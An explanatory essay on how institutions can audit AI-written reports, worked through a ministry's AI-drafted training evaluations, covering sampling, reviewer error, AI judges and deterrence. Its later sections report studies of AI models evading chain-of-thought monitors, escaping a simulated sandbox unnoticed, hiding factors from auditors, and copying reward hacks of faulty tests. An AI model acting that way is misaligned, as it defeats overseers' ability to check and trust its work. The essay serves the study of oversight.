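Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on a case where they knew the answer. They gave an AI model 160 questions about codes in linked tables. The model got 65% wrong when finding the code from a project name took three lookups, and 7.5% wrong when it took one. JANUS confirmed this pattern, four others that overlapped with it, and one unrelated pattern. It found nothing in samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks.

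Those two results don't show that the errors were scattered. In simulations with samples of similar size, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. It reached about 80% only when the difference was between 36 and 47 points, depending on the sample. Standard statistical tests with the same holdout check also found nothing in the benchmarks.

The holdout set is still useful. In a separate analysis of one benchmark, questions about texts dense with names had a lower error rate than other questions, by 36 points in the discovery set but only 5 in the holdout set.

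The ministry found too few errors to use JANUS. Suppose 48 of its 240 checked evaluations had a low survey response, 24 in each set. The holdout set could show a ten-point difference only if all three errors were among its 24 low-response evaluations, because two errors would make only 8.3%. The discovery set would then contain no errors, and the auditors would have had no reason to suspect low survey response. The ministry would need many more checks or a batch with many more errors.

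JANUS also requires a verdict on every report it examines, so it can't include the 60 unchecked evaluations. The closest substitute is to use a property that measures difficulty among the checked evaluations, such as "more than a fifth of the trainees are missing from the payroll records". If errors were much more common in evaluations with this property, the ministry should expect the 60 to be worse still. If they were not, officials could more reasonably assume that the 60 resemble the rest, though they would still have no payroll figures to confirm it.

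## When the truth is expensive, late or disputed

The limits that the ministry calculates from its samples are reliable only if its reviewers' verdicts are right. The optimist's fourth premise is that reviewers recognise the errors they see. Whether they do depends first on what they compare the report with, because easy comparisons expose only some kinds of error.

### Five levels of checking

One of the ministry's evaluations states that 64% of the 50 people who took a welding course, or 32 of them, were in work a year later. It cites the provider's follow-up survey. A reviewer can check this at five levels, with costs that might look like this:

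| Question | What the reviewer does | Time per evaluation | Evaluations covered by 3,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Looks for the survey file | 2 minutes | all 10,000 |
| Does the figure match the source? | Looks for 64% in the survey summary | 10 minutes | all 10,000 |
| Does the calculation reproduce? | Recounts the individual answers | 1 hour | 3,000 |
| Are the records right? | Traces the trainees in payroll records | 10 hours | 300 |
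| Did the programme cause the result? | Compares trainees with similar people who didn't take the course | 500 hours | 6 |

The ministry's 300 spot checks are at the fourth level. The welding evaluation could pass checks at the first three levels and fail at the fourth. The survey file exists, its summary gives 64%, and 32 of the 50 answers are "yes". But ten of those 32 people were about to start jobs that fell through, so the payroll records show only 22 in work, or 44%. If 42% of similar people who never took the course were also in work, the course helped about one trainee in 50.

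Passing a check rules out only the errors that the check could have exposed. Work that passes at the first level can still have many errors at the second. Of the KPMG citations that led to a real source, little more than a third fully supported the claim.

Passing a superficial check can be weak evidence that an analysis is right. In *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues asked seven AI models whether simulated bank transfers were part of money-laundering schemes. They then automatically checked 1,000 samples of the models' written reasoning for things that good reasoning would mention, such as features of the transfers and names of known laundering patterns. The reasoning passed in 84.5% of cases where the verdict was right, but also in 56.2% of cases where the verdict was wrong.

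Right verdicts were therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to pass as wrong ones. If 90% of the verdicts were right, a pass would raise the chance that a particular verdict was right from 90% to 93%. The numbers may be different for other tasks. The prompts also didn't clearly mark which transfer the models had to judge, so some of the reasoning that passed may have been about the wrong transfer.

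A single programme may be unable to reach the fifth level, however much it spends. Suppose the ministry had used a lottery to place 50 applicants on the welding course and 50 in a comparison group. Chance alone would typically shift the difference between the two groups by about 10 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of five points, the ministry would need almost 1,600 people in each group, but the course takes 50 a year.

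### Reviewers who miss errors

Reviewers also make mistakes at the level they have chosen. One might match a trainee to the wrong person in the payroll records, or accept a note that explains away a gap. If a share p of the evaluations is wrong and reviewers recognise a share d of those, a random check reports an error with probability p × d. The rule of three then becomes

p ≈ 3/(n × d).

If reviewers catch half of the errors, 300 clean checks support only the claim that at most 2% of the evaluations are wrong, which is twice the limit for perfect reviewers. If they catch only 10%, as was the case earlier for errors with a false explanation, the limit is 10%.

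The ministry could have a second reviewer repeat every check. If the two reviewers' misses are unrelated, together they catch 75% of errors and the limit falls to 1.3%. Checking 300 more evaluations instead would take the same effort and lower the limit further, to 1%. Repeating the checks does show how often the reviewers disagree, which is a clue to how much they miss. But if both reviewers believe the same false note, the second check adds nothing and their agreement is misleading.

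### False alarms

Reviewers can also mark a correct evaluation as wrong, perhaps because a trainee changed her surname or an employer filed its payroll data late. Suppose 2% of the evaluations are wrong, reviewers catch 60% of those, and they raise false alarms on 3% of the correct ones. The share they report as wrong is

0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.1%.

In a sample of 300, the reviewers would flag about 12 evaluations as wrong, of which fewer than four actually are. The reported error rate is twice the true one, even though the reviewers miss 40% of the errors. They would still report an error rate of 3% in a batch with no errors.

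If the ministry knows how often its reviewers err, it can correct for this. With q as the reported rate, d as the detection rate and f as the false-alarm rate, the true error rate is

p = (q − f)/(d − f).

Here that gives (0.0414 − 0.03)/(0.60 − 0.03), or 2%. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the researchers who published it in 1978.

The formula is unreliable when errors are rare, because it then subtracts two numbers that are almost equal. If the false-alarm rate is 3% but the ministry believes it is 4%, the estimate drops from 2% to about 0.3%. If the ministry believes it is 2%, the estimate rises to 3.7%. By chance, about one sample in eight would also contain so few reported errors that the formula gives an error rate below zero.

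The formula also fails when reviewers can barely tell wrong evaluations from right ones. With a detection rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, the divisor is 0.02, so a one-percentage-point change in the reported rate moves the estimate by 50 percentage points. If the two rates are equal, the reviewers' verdicts carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

When reviewers mark only a few reports as wrong, rechecking those reports is better than using a formula. Rechecking 12 evaluations takes about 120 hours. If this removes all the false alarms, the reported rate falls to 1.2%, and the ministry only has to divide that rate by 0.6 to allow for the errors its reviewers missed.

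### Calibrating an AI judge

An AI judge could grade all 10,000 evaluations for less than the cost of a few human checks. It might read each evaluation alongside the provider's files, which is at best a third-level check. To find out how well its verdicts match the payroll records, the ministry needs some evaluations that both the judge and a human reviewer have checked.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, describe how to use such a set to certify a rate. For the ministry, the method would work as follows:

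1. Reviewers check a random sample of evaluations, and the judge grades the same ones. Taking the reviewers' verdicts as correct, the ministry estimates the judge's detection rate d and false-alarm rate f.
2. The ministry picks the highest error rate it will accept, L, and works out what share the judge would flag at exactly that rate: t = f + (d − f) × L.
3. It lowers this threshold to allow for chance. With N evaluations graded by the judge, and n₁ wrong and n₀ correct ones in the human-checked sample, the new threshold at 95% confidence is

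c = t − 1.645 × √[ t(1 − t)/N + L² × d(1 − d)/n₁ + (1 − L)² × f(1 − f)/n₀ ].

4. The judge grades the whole batch, and the ministry certifies the limit L only if the share flagged is below c.

The first term under the root shrinks as the judge grades more evaluations. The other two depend only on the human-checked sample, so even if the judge is free to run, more grading can't remove the uncertainty about its error rates.

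When errors are rare, using the judge may raise the error limit that the ministry can certify. Suppose the ministry's reviewers find six wrong evaluations in 300. The judge flags five of those six, nine of the 294 correct ones, and 4.7% of the whole batch. With this method, the ministry can certify that at most about 4.5% of its evaluations are wrong, whereas the 300 human checks alone would have supported a limit of about 3.9%.

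Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which the judge helps. If it can grade a very large number of reports and the true error rate is p, it beats the human checks alone only if

(d − f)² × p(1 − p) > L² × d(1 − d)/p + (1 − L)² × f(1 − f)/(1 − p).

A judge that catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct work meets this condition if 15% of the reports are wrong and the limit is 25%. If 2% are wrong and the limit is 5%, a judge that catches 90% of errors helps only if it wrongly flags less than about 0.5% of correct work.

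In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, the method kept the risk of certifying a bad model close to the intended 5%. With good judges, it also rejected fewer acceptable models than direct checking did. But Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may be inaccurate when failures are rare. If the ministry's sample contains three wrong evaluations and the judge catches all three, the judge's true detection rate could still be as low as 37%, yet the formula for c would set d(1 − d) to zero, as if the judge were certain to catch every error. Feng and colleagues suggest using exact bounds for small counts.

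### A judge's error rates on other work

The calibration also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the work it grades as on the work people checked. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) examines what happens when those rates differ. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which experts and three AI judges assessed whether AI agents' attempts at tasks on websites had succeeded. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the real successes in the shortest third of the attempts, but between 18% and 48% in the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun that analysis, and they note that it doesn't show that length alone caused the drop.

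A ministry that calibrated its judge on short evaluations could be badly misled about long ones. Suppose the judge catches 80% of errors in short evaluations but only 30% in long ones, with 3% false alarms in both. If 5% of the long evaluations are wrong, the judge flags 4.4% of them. Correcting that figure with the rates for short evaluations gives an estimated error rate of 1.8%.

The same problem arises when an institution compares AI systems that work in different ways, even if the judge is not told which system it is grading. On a partly simulated benchmark with four agents, Ameur and colleagues corrected each agent's score using the judge's exact average error rates. The corrected scores were still off by up to 24.5 percentage points, and none of the 250 attempts ranked the four agents correctly.

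Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict doesn't generally fix this. With three independent attempts, the majority verdict raises accuracy from 80% to 90% on a kind of case the judge usually gets right, but lowers it from 40% to 35% on a kind it usually gets wrong. Using several different judges also helps less than it seems to if they tend to make the same mistakes.

One could instead measure the judge's error rates separately for each kind of work. Ameur and colleagues divided tasks into 48 groups by length, type and use of tools. Even with 4,800 human verdicts for calibration, the estimates were off by an average of 7.7 points. Estimates based on a random human audit of 12% of the agents' own work were off by about two points.

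The audit works better because it measures the judge's mistakes in the work that needs a verdict. The auditor uses the judge's grades to predict how likely each report is to be wrong, then has people check a random sample and adds the average gap between their verdicts and the predictions to the average prediction. Poor predictions widen the margin of error but don't bias the estimate. A ministry that uses a judge therefore still needs people to check a random sample of each new batch.

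### Unverified is not false

Human checks may also end without a clear verdict. Suppose an evaluation reports that 32 of 50 welding trainees, or 64%, are in work. A payroll check of those 32 might confirm 26, find that one was drawing unemployment benefit all quarter, and find no record of the other five. If the evaluation is right about the 18 people it counts as out of work, the true share is between 52% and 62%, depending on how many of those five were working. The reported 64% would meet the ministry's five-point standard if the true share were 62%, but not if it were 52%.

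*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) shows how much can depend on such cases. Heather Renze had AI models draft a book of 366 short daily entries about her life, each built around a remembered scene. The models' documented inputs were a template, two sample entries and a quotation for each day. An AI auditor later compared every scene with her memoirs, talks and other records. It could confirm only 12, so 96.7% of the entries failed verification, but the records contradicted 19, or 5.2%. In most of the rest, the AI had used real people, employers and places in a scene that appears in no record.

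The audit's results are consistent with an error rate anywhere from 5.2% to 96.7%. The true rate is probably near the top of that range, because models that hadn't seen the records could hardly have guessed what happened to Renze. But that conclusion depends on knowing how the AI wrote the entries. A failed search alone can't distinguish an invented scene from a real one that nobody wrote down. The auditor listed claims about Renze's education as a recurring falsehood until Renze confirmed that they were true.

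Renze acknowledges that using an AI model to audit AI writing is circular. Two more AI raters each reassessed 60 entries. They agreed with the original auditor on whether a scene was confirmed in 95% and 98% of cases, but on the exact category in only 63% and 82%. One entry mentioned 80-hour weeks at the software company Evernote. Renze's job there is well documented but the hours are not, and the raters disagreed about whether this was a real setting with an invented detail or a claim with no basis. The category rules allowed either reading.

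In such cases, better detection doesn't help until someone decides what counts as wrong. The ministry's reviewers need to decide whether one shift a week counts as being in work before they see the results. They should also report confirmed, contradicted and unverifiable figures separately. If they can only mark figures "right" or "wrong", two equally careful reviewers could report very different error rates for the same batch.

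### Reading the AI's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it might seem an easier alternative to establishing the truth. If the ministry's AI system wrote "no survey answers on file, so I'll use last year's figure", a reviewer would know to distrust the evaluation without opening the payroll records.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, provides some support for this approach. It found that monitors that read a model's reasoning detect misbehaviour better than monitors that see only its actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

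The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2026 that this kind of oversight is getting harder because several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*). In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

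凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about AISI's research, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit was about six minutes for models AISI had tested earlier. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

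In another test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which it refused to try, which were 64% of the total. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

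OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better basic training, in which a model learns to predict text, improves its ability to reason without writing anything down. Later training by trial and error, or on text from other models, can give it more control over what it writes. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect indicators, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

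These studies are about catching AI systems that do something undesirable, but an evaluation can be wrong without any misbehaviour. If a provider's file lists 32 people in work and only 22 of them are, the AI system can reason openly and correctly from the file and still arrive at 64%. Reading the reasoning may reveal an invented figure or a skipped step, so it is a useful addition to the lower levels of checking, but it can't replace the payroll records.

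### Truths that arrive late

Some facts don't exist yet when the ministry needs them. Suppose the AI system also forecasts what share of each programme's trainees will be in work five years after the course. If it writes 10,000 forecasts a year, the ministry will have received 50,000 before it can check the first batch. Christiano uses k for the number of decisions an AI system makes before anyone can correct it, and here k may be 50,000. By the time of that first check, the AI company will probably have replaced the model several times, so the results will be about a system no longer in use.

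The usual substitute is an early sign of the later result. Suppose that among past trainees, 80% of those in work after three months were also in work after five years, compared with 30% of the others. For a course with 70% in work after three months, the ministry would predict

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 65%

after five years. The early figure plays the same role as an AI judge's verdict, and the ministry has measured its error rates on earlier trainees. Those rates can change too. If providers learn that the ministry judges them on the three-month figure, they may place people in temporary jobs. A course could then report 90% after three months, which the old rates turn into a forecast of 75%, while its trainees do no better in the long run than before.

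The ministry can still file its forecasts unaltered and score them when the results come in. The scores would come too late to correct decisions based on those forecasts, but they would show whether three-month figures are worth using at all. They might also justify more trust in a later model that forecasts from the same kind of evidence, as long as providers haven't changed how they behave.

### Truths that are dangerous to test

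Other claims could be tested directly, but the test would be too dangerous. Suppose an AI-written evaluation concludes that the welding course could cut its safety training from five days to one without causing more injuries. The ministry could find out by cutting the training and counting the injuries. It could instead give trainees a written safety test after one day, which would hurt nobody but might be a poor measure of how they behave when welding.

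*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of AISI's alignment team for colleagues, describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works, but if it fails the patients may die. Experiments in a petri dish are safe but may not predict what the drug does in people. Many fields have useful steps in between. For example, a developer can test an AI trader with virtual money, then with a small amount of real money.

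The note argues that research on AI safety may lack such steps. Directly testing whether a method would keep an AI system far more capable than people under control would require building the system and seeing what happens. The safe alternative is to ask human evaluators whether the research looks good, but training on their approval has the drawbacks described earlier. The note leaves open how much experiments on today's models reveal about much more capable ones. A commenter replied that AI has so far advanced in many small steps, so each new model may be similar enough to the last for earlier evidence to remain useful.

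Intermediate tests can also miss changes in the rate of rare events. The ministry could try the shorter safety training on 60 closely supervised trainees and stop at the first injury. If nobody got hurt, it could rule out only injury rates above about 5%, and only for trainees under close supervision. Suppose one welder in 200 normally suffers a serious injury. Even if the shorter training doubled that rate, the trial would have about a 55% chance of ending without a serious injury.

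## Whether the threat of a check keeps reports honest

The optimist's fifth premise is that checks prevent errors as well as find them. If writers take more care because someone may check their work, the ministry's 300 checks also improve the 9,700 evaluations that nobody checks. The size of that improvement depends on what the writer stands to lose, and on who or what the writer is.

### How large the penalty must be

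Suppose a writer gains V from a false report if the ministry misses it and loses L if the ministry catches it. An honest report brings no gain and no loss. If P is the chance that the ministry catches a false report, then a false report brings the writer, on average,

(1 − P)V − PL.

Misreporting doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which means that

P(V + L) ≥ V.

The ministry checks 3% of its evaluations. If its reviewers recognise 60% of the false ones they check, P is 0.03 × 0.60, or 1.8%, and L must be at least about 55 times V (0.982/0.018). On hard-to-check cases, where reviewers might recognise only 5%, L must be at least about 670 times V.

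For example, suppose the ministry pays the AI company $200 per evaluation to cover the cost of phoning trainees who didn't answer the survey. A company that bills for the calls but lets the AI system invent the answers keeps $200 each time. For each case it catches, the ministry would have to take back the $200 and charge a penalty of about $10,900 to deter this. If the company skipped the calls for all 10,000 evaluations, reviewers would catch about 180. The penalties would come to about $1.96 million, the same amount the company would keep from the other 9,820.

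If the largest penalty the ministry can impose is ten times the gain, it needs to catch one false evaluation in 11. With a 60% detection rate, that takes about 1,500 checks instead of 300.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, derive a similar condition for AI agents that negotiate with each other, and add the cost of producing each report. Inventing an answer is usually cheaper than finding it out, and the writer keeps that saving even if the ministry later rejects the report. The saving therefore belongs on the right-hand side of the condition, next to V, and makes misreporting harder to deter. (The condition printed in the paper has the two costs the wrong way round, as its own payoff formulas show.)

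False alarms also weaken the threat, because an honest writer then sometimes pays the penalty too. If the ministry checks a share s of reports, and d and f are again its reviewers' detection and false-alarm rates, the penalty must satisfy

L ≥ V × (1 − sd) / (s(d − f)).

With 3% of reports checked, this gives:

| Detection rate | Penalty needed without false alarms | Penalty needed with 3% false alarms |
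|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32 × V | 33 × V |
| 60% | 55 × V | 57 × V |
| 5% | 670 × V | 1,660 × V |

False alarms hardly matter when reviewers are good at spotting false reports. But the threat of a check almost disappears when reviewers flag false reports only slightly more often than honest ones, and if they flag both equally often, no penalty is large enough to keep reports honest.

Actual penalties can be much smaller. Deloitte refunded part of its fee after the errors in its report for the Australian government. The damage to its reputation may have cost it more than the refund, but a ministry can't set the size of that loss in advance.

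### Losing the whole contract

The ministry could instead threaten to cancel the company's contract the first time it catches a false evaluation. This is a strong threat against widespread distortion. If the company falsifies 100 evaluations and reviewers recognise 60% of those they check, the chance that they catch at least one is

1 − 0.982¹⁰⁰ ≈ 84%.

If the company falsifies only the evaluation of the large retraining scheme, its chance of being caught is 1.8%. If it falsifies 100 evaluations of courses for the self-employed, where reviewers recognise 5% of false reports, the chance is 14%.

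However, the ministry would often punish an honest company. If 200 evaluations are wrong by accident, reviewers will catch at least one of them 97% of the time. A company that expects to lose its contract over an honest mistake will charge more for the work or decline it. To avoid this, the ministry has to distinguish lies from mistakes, or cancel the contract only if the errors are numerous or tend to favor the company.

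### Who has something to lose

The condition applies most directly to the AI company, because it can lose money and future work. The company may gain from distorting a report in ways other than saving effort. For example, a company that also sells software to training providers might prefer not to embarrass them.

The official who commissions the evaluations may also want favourable results. An official whose career depends on the training programme can choose a company known for generous figures, or write instructions that count anyone with a job offer as employed. A fine for the company won't deter this official, who may even be in charge of the checks.

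The AI model has no money or career to lose. A check can change what the model writes in two ways. The model's developer can use the results in later training, so that the next version writes fewer reports of the kind that failed the check. Or someone can tell the model in its instructions that a reviewer may check its work and what will happen as a result. If neither happens, the model writes the 10,000th evaluation as it would have without any checks.

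In training, V and L are points in a score instead of dollars, and the same condition determines whether false reports score better on average. The developer can make L as large as it likes without bankrupting anyone, an advantage over fining a company. But the penalty applies only to errors that reviewers catch, which may be very few. If 100 evaluations contain invented figures, the ministry's checks will catch about two, so the model will have little to learn from.

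Penalties can't deter honest mistakes the way they deter lies. If a model misreads 26% as 62% without detecting the error, a warning about payroll checks doesn't supply the right figure. A penalty can still make such mistakes rarer if it leads the company to spend money on preventing them. With a penalty of $10,900 and a 1.8% chance of paying it, each error costs the company $196 on average, so the company should be willing to spend up to that much to avoid one. For an error that reviewers recognise only 5% of the time, the figure is about $16. A company that responds sensibly to the checks will therefore put most of its effort into preventing errors in the evaluations that are easy to check.

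### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that checks can change what people report comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which visits three times and measures emissions. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one would have cost about 40,000 for a typical textile plant. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

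Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change these arrangements for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The change had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of a fee from the factory.
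- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these repeat visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

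Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited factories under the old system to measure how accurate those auditors' readings were. Auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found 59% of them above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as legal.

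Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the factories under the new one, so better firms joining the scheme does not fully explain the improvement. Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution. The dirtiest factories made the largest reductions, which fits the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit.

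This result can't be credited to back-checks alone, because the researchers introduced the changes together and the experiment can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues argue that back-checks alone would give auditors only a weak reason to be honest, because an auditor who depends on factories for work still benefits from a reputation for leniency. Higher pay alone wouldn't help much, since auditors could keep the money and still not take the measurements, but combined with checks it gives them more to lose if they are caught.

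The evidence about the separate parts is weaker. Reported pollution at factories in the new system jumped at the start of the second year, just when pay began to depend on accuracy. It did not jump at the other factories, but the researchers had not randomised the timing of the pay change. They also found tentative signs that auditors reported more accurately soon after an unexpected back-check at a factory under the old system.

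The checks in Gujarat were also much stronger than the ministry's. If the engineers recognised every false reading they checked, P was 20%, and a loss of four times the gain would have been enough to deter a false reading. The engineers could measure the same chimney a few days later, while the ministry's reviewers may have no record of a self-employed trainee. Even so, some false reporting continued under the new system, with 39% of the auditors' particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings. The experiment lasted two years, and the researchers warn that over a longer period the people doing the back-checks might start colluding with the auditors.

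The ministry could copy the other parts of the package as well as the checks. If the officials who run the training programmes also choose the AI company and decide whether to renew its contract, the company is in much the same position as an auditor under Gujarat's old system. The finance ministry could choose and pay the company instead, at a price that covers the work, and have a third body do the checks.

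### Tax returns in Denmark

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) tested the threat of a check more directly, through an experiment with a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent randomly chosen people from both halves a letter warning of a possible audit.

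People who had been audited declared substantially more self-reported income the following year, which suggests that they now thought the tax authority more likely to catch evasion. The letters also raised self-reported income, and raised it more when they stated a higher probability of an audit. These results support the optimist's premise even for income that nobody else reports to the authorities, where one might expect the threat to be weakest.

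But the audits also showed how much honesty depends on independent records. People evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that a third party, such as an employer, also reported to the tax authority, and on 37% of the income that only they reported. Third parties reported about 95% of all income, which implies that people evaded tax on about 2% of the total, and that nearly nine tenths of this evasion came from the 5% with no outside record.

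The researchers explain the gap mainly by the chance of getting caught. But they randomised audits and letters, not kinds of income, so some of the gap could reflect differences between people who have mostly wages and people who run businesses. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes the low overall evasion in rich countries more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat.

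The ministry's payroll records serve the same purpose as the employer's report. If the ministry automatically compared every evaluation with them, reporting a false figure for an ordinary course would be very risky, however few full checks the reviewers made. Figures for taxi drivers and market gardeners would still be like self-reported income. A letter threatening a check may make those figures somewhat more honest, but a tax inspector can demand invoices and bank statements. The ministry would need a similar power over former trainees, who have little reason to cooperate.

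An AI company can also learn more from checks than a taxpayer can. Most taxpayers rarely or never go through an audit, and the Danes who did became more cautious afterwards. A company that wrote all 10,000 evaluations sees the results of 300 checks every year. If reviewers question its figures for welding courses but never those for taxi-driving courses, it will soon learn that it can be careless with the taxi-driving figures.

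### Checks that the report itself attracts

Institutions often choose which reports to check based on what the reports say. The ministry might send a reviewer every evaluation that mentions missing survey answers, since those seem the most likely to be wrong. The company could then avoid checks by not mentioning missing answers.

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for AI models that explain their own answers. A model might have to say which of two job candidates is more likely to be hired, then rate how much each factor, such as experience, punctuality or race, influenced its answer. An auditor can test a rating by changing one factor, such as a candidate's race, and seeing whether the answer changes. Each test costs money, so the auditor tests only some factors.

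Let t be the true influence of a factor, meaning the share of such changes that alter the answer, and r the influence that the model reports. The auditor estimates t from n trials and deducts points for the squared difference between the estimate and r. On average, a model loses

(r − t)² + t(1 − t)/n

points for each factor that the auditor tests. The first part is zero for an honest model. The second comes from chance variation in a small number of trials, and even an honest model can't avoid it.

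Suppose a factor changes the answer half the time and the auditor makes three trials. An honest report of 0.5 loses 0.083 points on average if the auditor tests that factor, while a false report of 0 loses 0.333. If the auditor tests every factor with the same probability, the honest report loses fewer points on average. But if the auditor concentrates on the factors that the model rates as important, a factor reported as 0 escapes testing and loses the model no points, so the model does best by reporting 0.

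A bonus for each reported factor that the auditor tests has the opposite fault, because the model can earn it by claiming that irrelevant factors mattered. The better remedy is to set aside part of the testing budget for factors chosen regardless of the report. With m factors, a budget of k tests and a share α set aside, the expected number of tests of a factor is

αk/m + (1 − α)k × r/(sum of all r).

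The first term is the floor. It stays the same whatever the model reports, so a factor can't escape all risk of a test.

Zhang and colleagues first tried these rules on a simulated agent that always chose the report with the best expected score. When tests followed the agent's ratings, it hid 37% of the factors by rating them 0. When tests were independent of the ratings, it reported every factor truthfully. Reserving at least 10% of the budget for independent tests was enough to make about 98% of reports truthful.

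Real models behaved less consistently. The researchers asked five models from Alibaba and DeepSeek to choose among several possible reports. When a table showed the expected reward for each report, the models nearly always hid the factors under the first rule and told the truth under the second. When they had only a description of the rule and had to work out the best choice themselves, they adapted much less. Over repeated rounds with feedback on their scores, their choices shifted in the predicted direction, most clearly for the two strongest models.

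So today's models can respond to an incentive if someone spells it out, but they don't reliably identify it on their own. With training they might not need to, because a developer who rewards a model according to such a rule will reinforce whatever kind of reporting scores well, whether or not the model can identify the incentive.

Not every misleading explanation was strategic. In one case, a model declined to answer a question about ten paragraphs and named a single paragraph as the reason, but altering any one of the ten changed its answer. The researchers think the model was wrong about its own behavior. Independent tests can reveal such a mistake, but the threat of a test would not have prevented it.

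The 10% floor is not a general rule, because the floor needed depends on how noisy the tests are. Suppose two of five factors each change the answer half the time and the others never do. With three trials per factor, the researchers' formula requires a floor of more than 45% for telling the truth to beat hiding everything. With 30 trials per factor, about 8% is enough. The 10% floor worked in the experiment because the measured effects were mostly clearer than in this example.

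Second, the simulated agent gained only a better score from hiding a factor, while the AI company may have other reasons to misreport. If the ministry used 270 of its checks on evaluations that admit to problems and only 30 on evaluations drawn at random from the whole batch, an evaluation that hid its problems would have a 0.3% chance of being checked. If a check catches hidden problems 60% of the time, the penalty would have to be about 555 times the gain to deter hiding them, ten times as much as with 300 random checks.

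Checking large programmes more often, as suggested earlier, doesn't create this problem as long as their sizes come from the budget, which the AI system can't alter. But using reported employment rates to choose which evaluations to check does create it. If reviewers check every figure above 80%, the company has a reason to report 79%, much as Gujarat's auditors reported pollution just below the limit.

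### What other agents learn from a caught cheat

Deterrence also depends on writers becoming more careful when they see a colleague caught, and recent experiments with AI agents suggest that they can become less careful instead. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on commercial models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

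When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents could read their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated too.

Agents cheated less when they could see that an earlier cheat had been rejected, but many still cheated. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The next agent could see the cheat and the verdict, and 34% of these agents still cheated. In another, the record showed an accepted cheat, followed by a line stating that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater. This reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

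Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copied cheats. Agents may have taken the reviewer's acceptance of a cheat as permission, and they often mentioned the acceptance when they explained their choice. Seeing a cheat also shows other agents a method that passes the test, even if the cheat was marked as rejected. The second explanation accounts better for the agents who copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected.

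The experiments don't rule out that a real penalty would deter cheating. The agents read that a teammate had been penalized, but nothing in the experiment made a penalty matter to them, and their models didn't learn from the outcome. Every task was also a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid had planted the first cheat. Models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the other results come from a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

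Warnings from honest teammates worked better, particularly if they came early. When the record showed a cheat but no verdict on it, 20% of agents cheated despite a warning in the team's chat. After the system had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

For the ministry, the danger comes from its own files. Suppose the AI system reads last year's evaluations before writing this year's, and one of the old evaluations contains an invented explanation for a gap in the payroll figures, with a reviewer's note rejecting it. The system may copy the explanation despite the note. Removing rejected evaluations from the files the system reads seems sensible, but Vaid leaves to future research whether this stops invented explanations from spreading.

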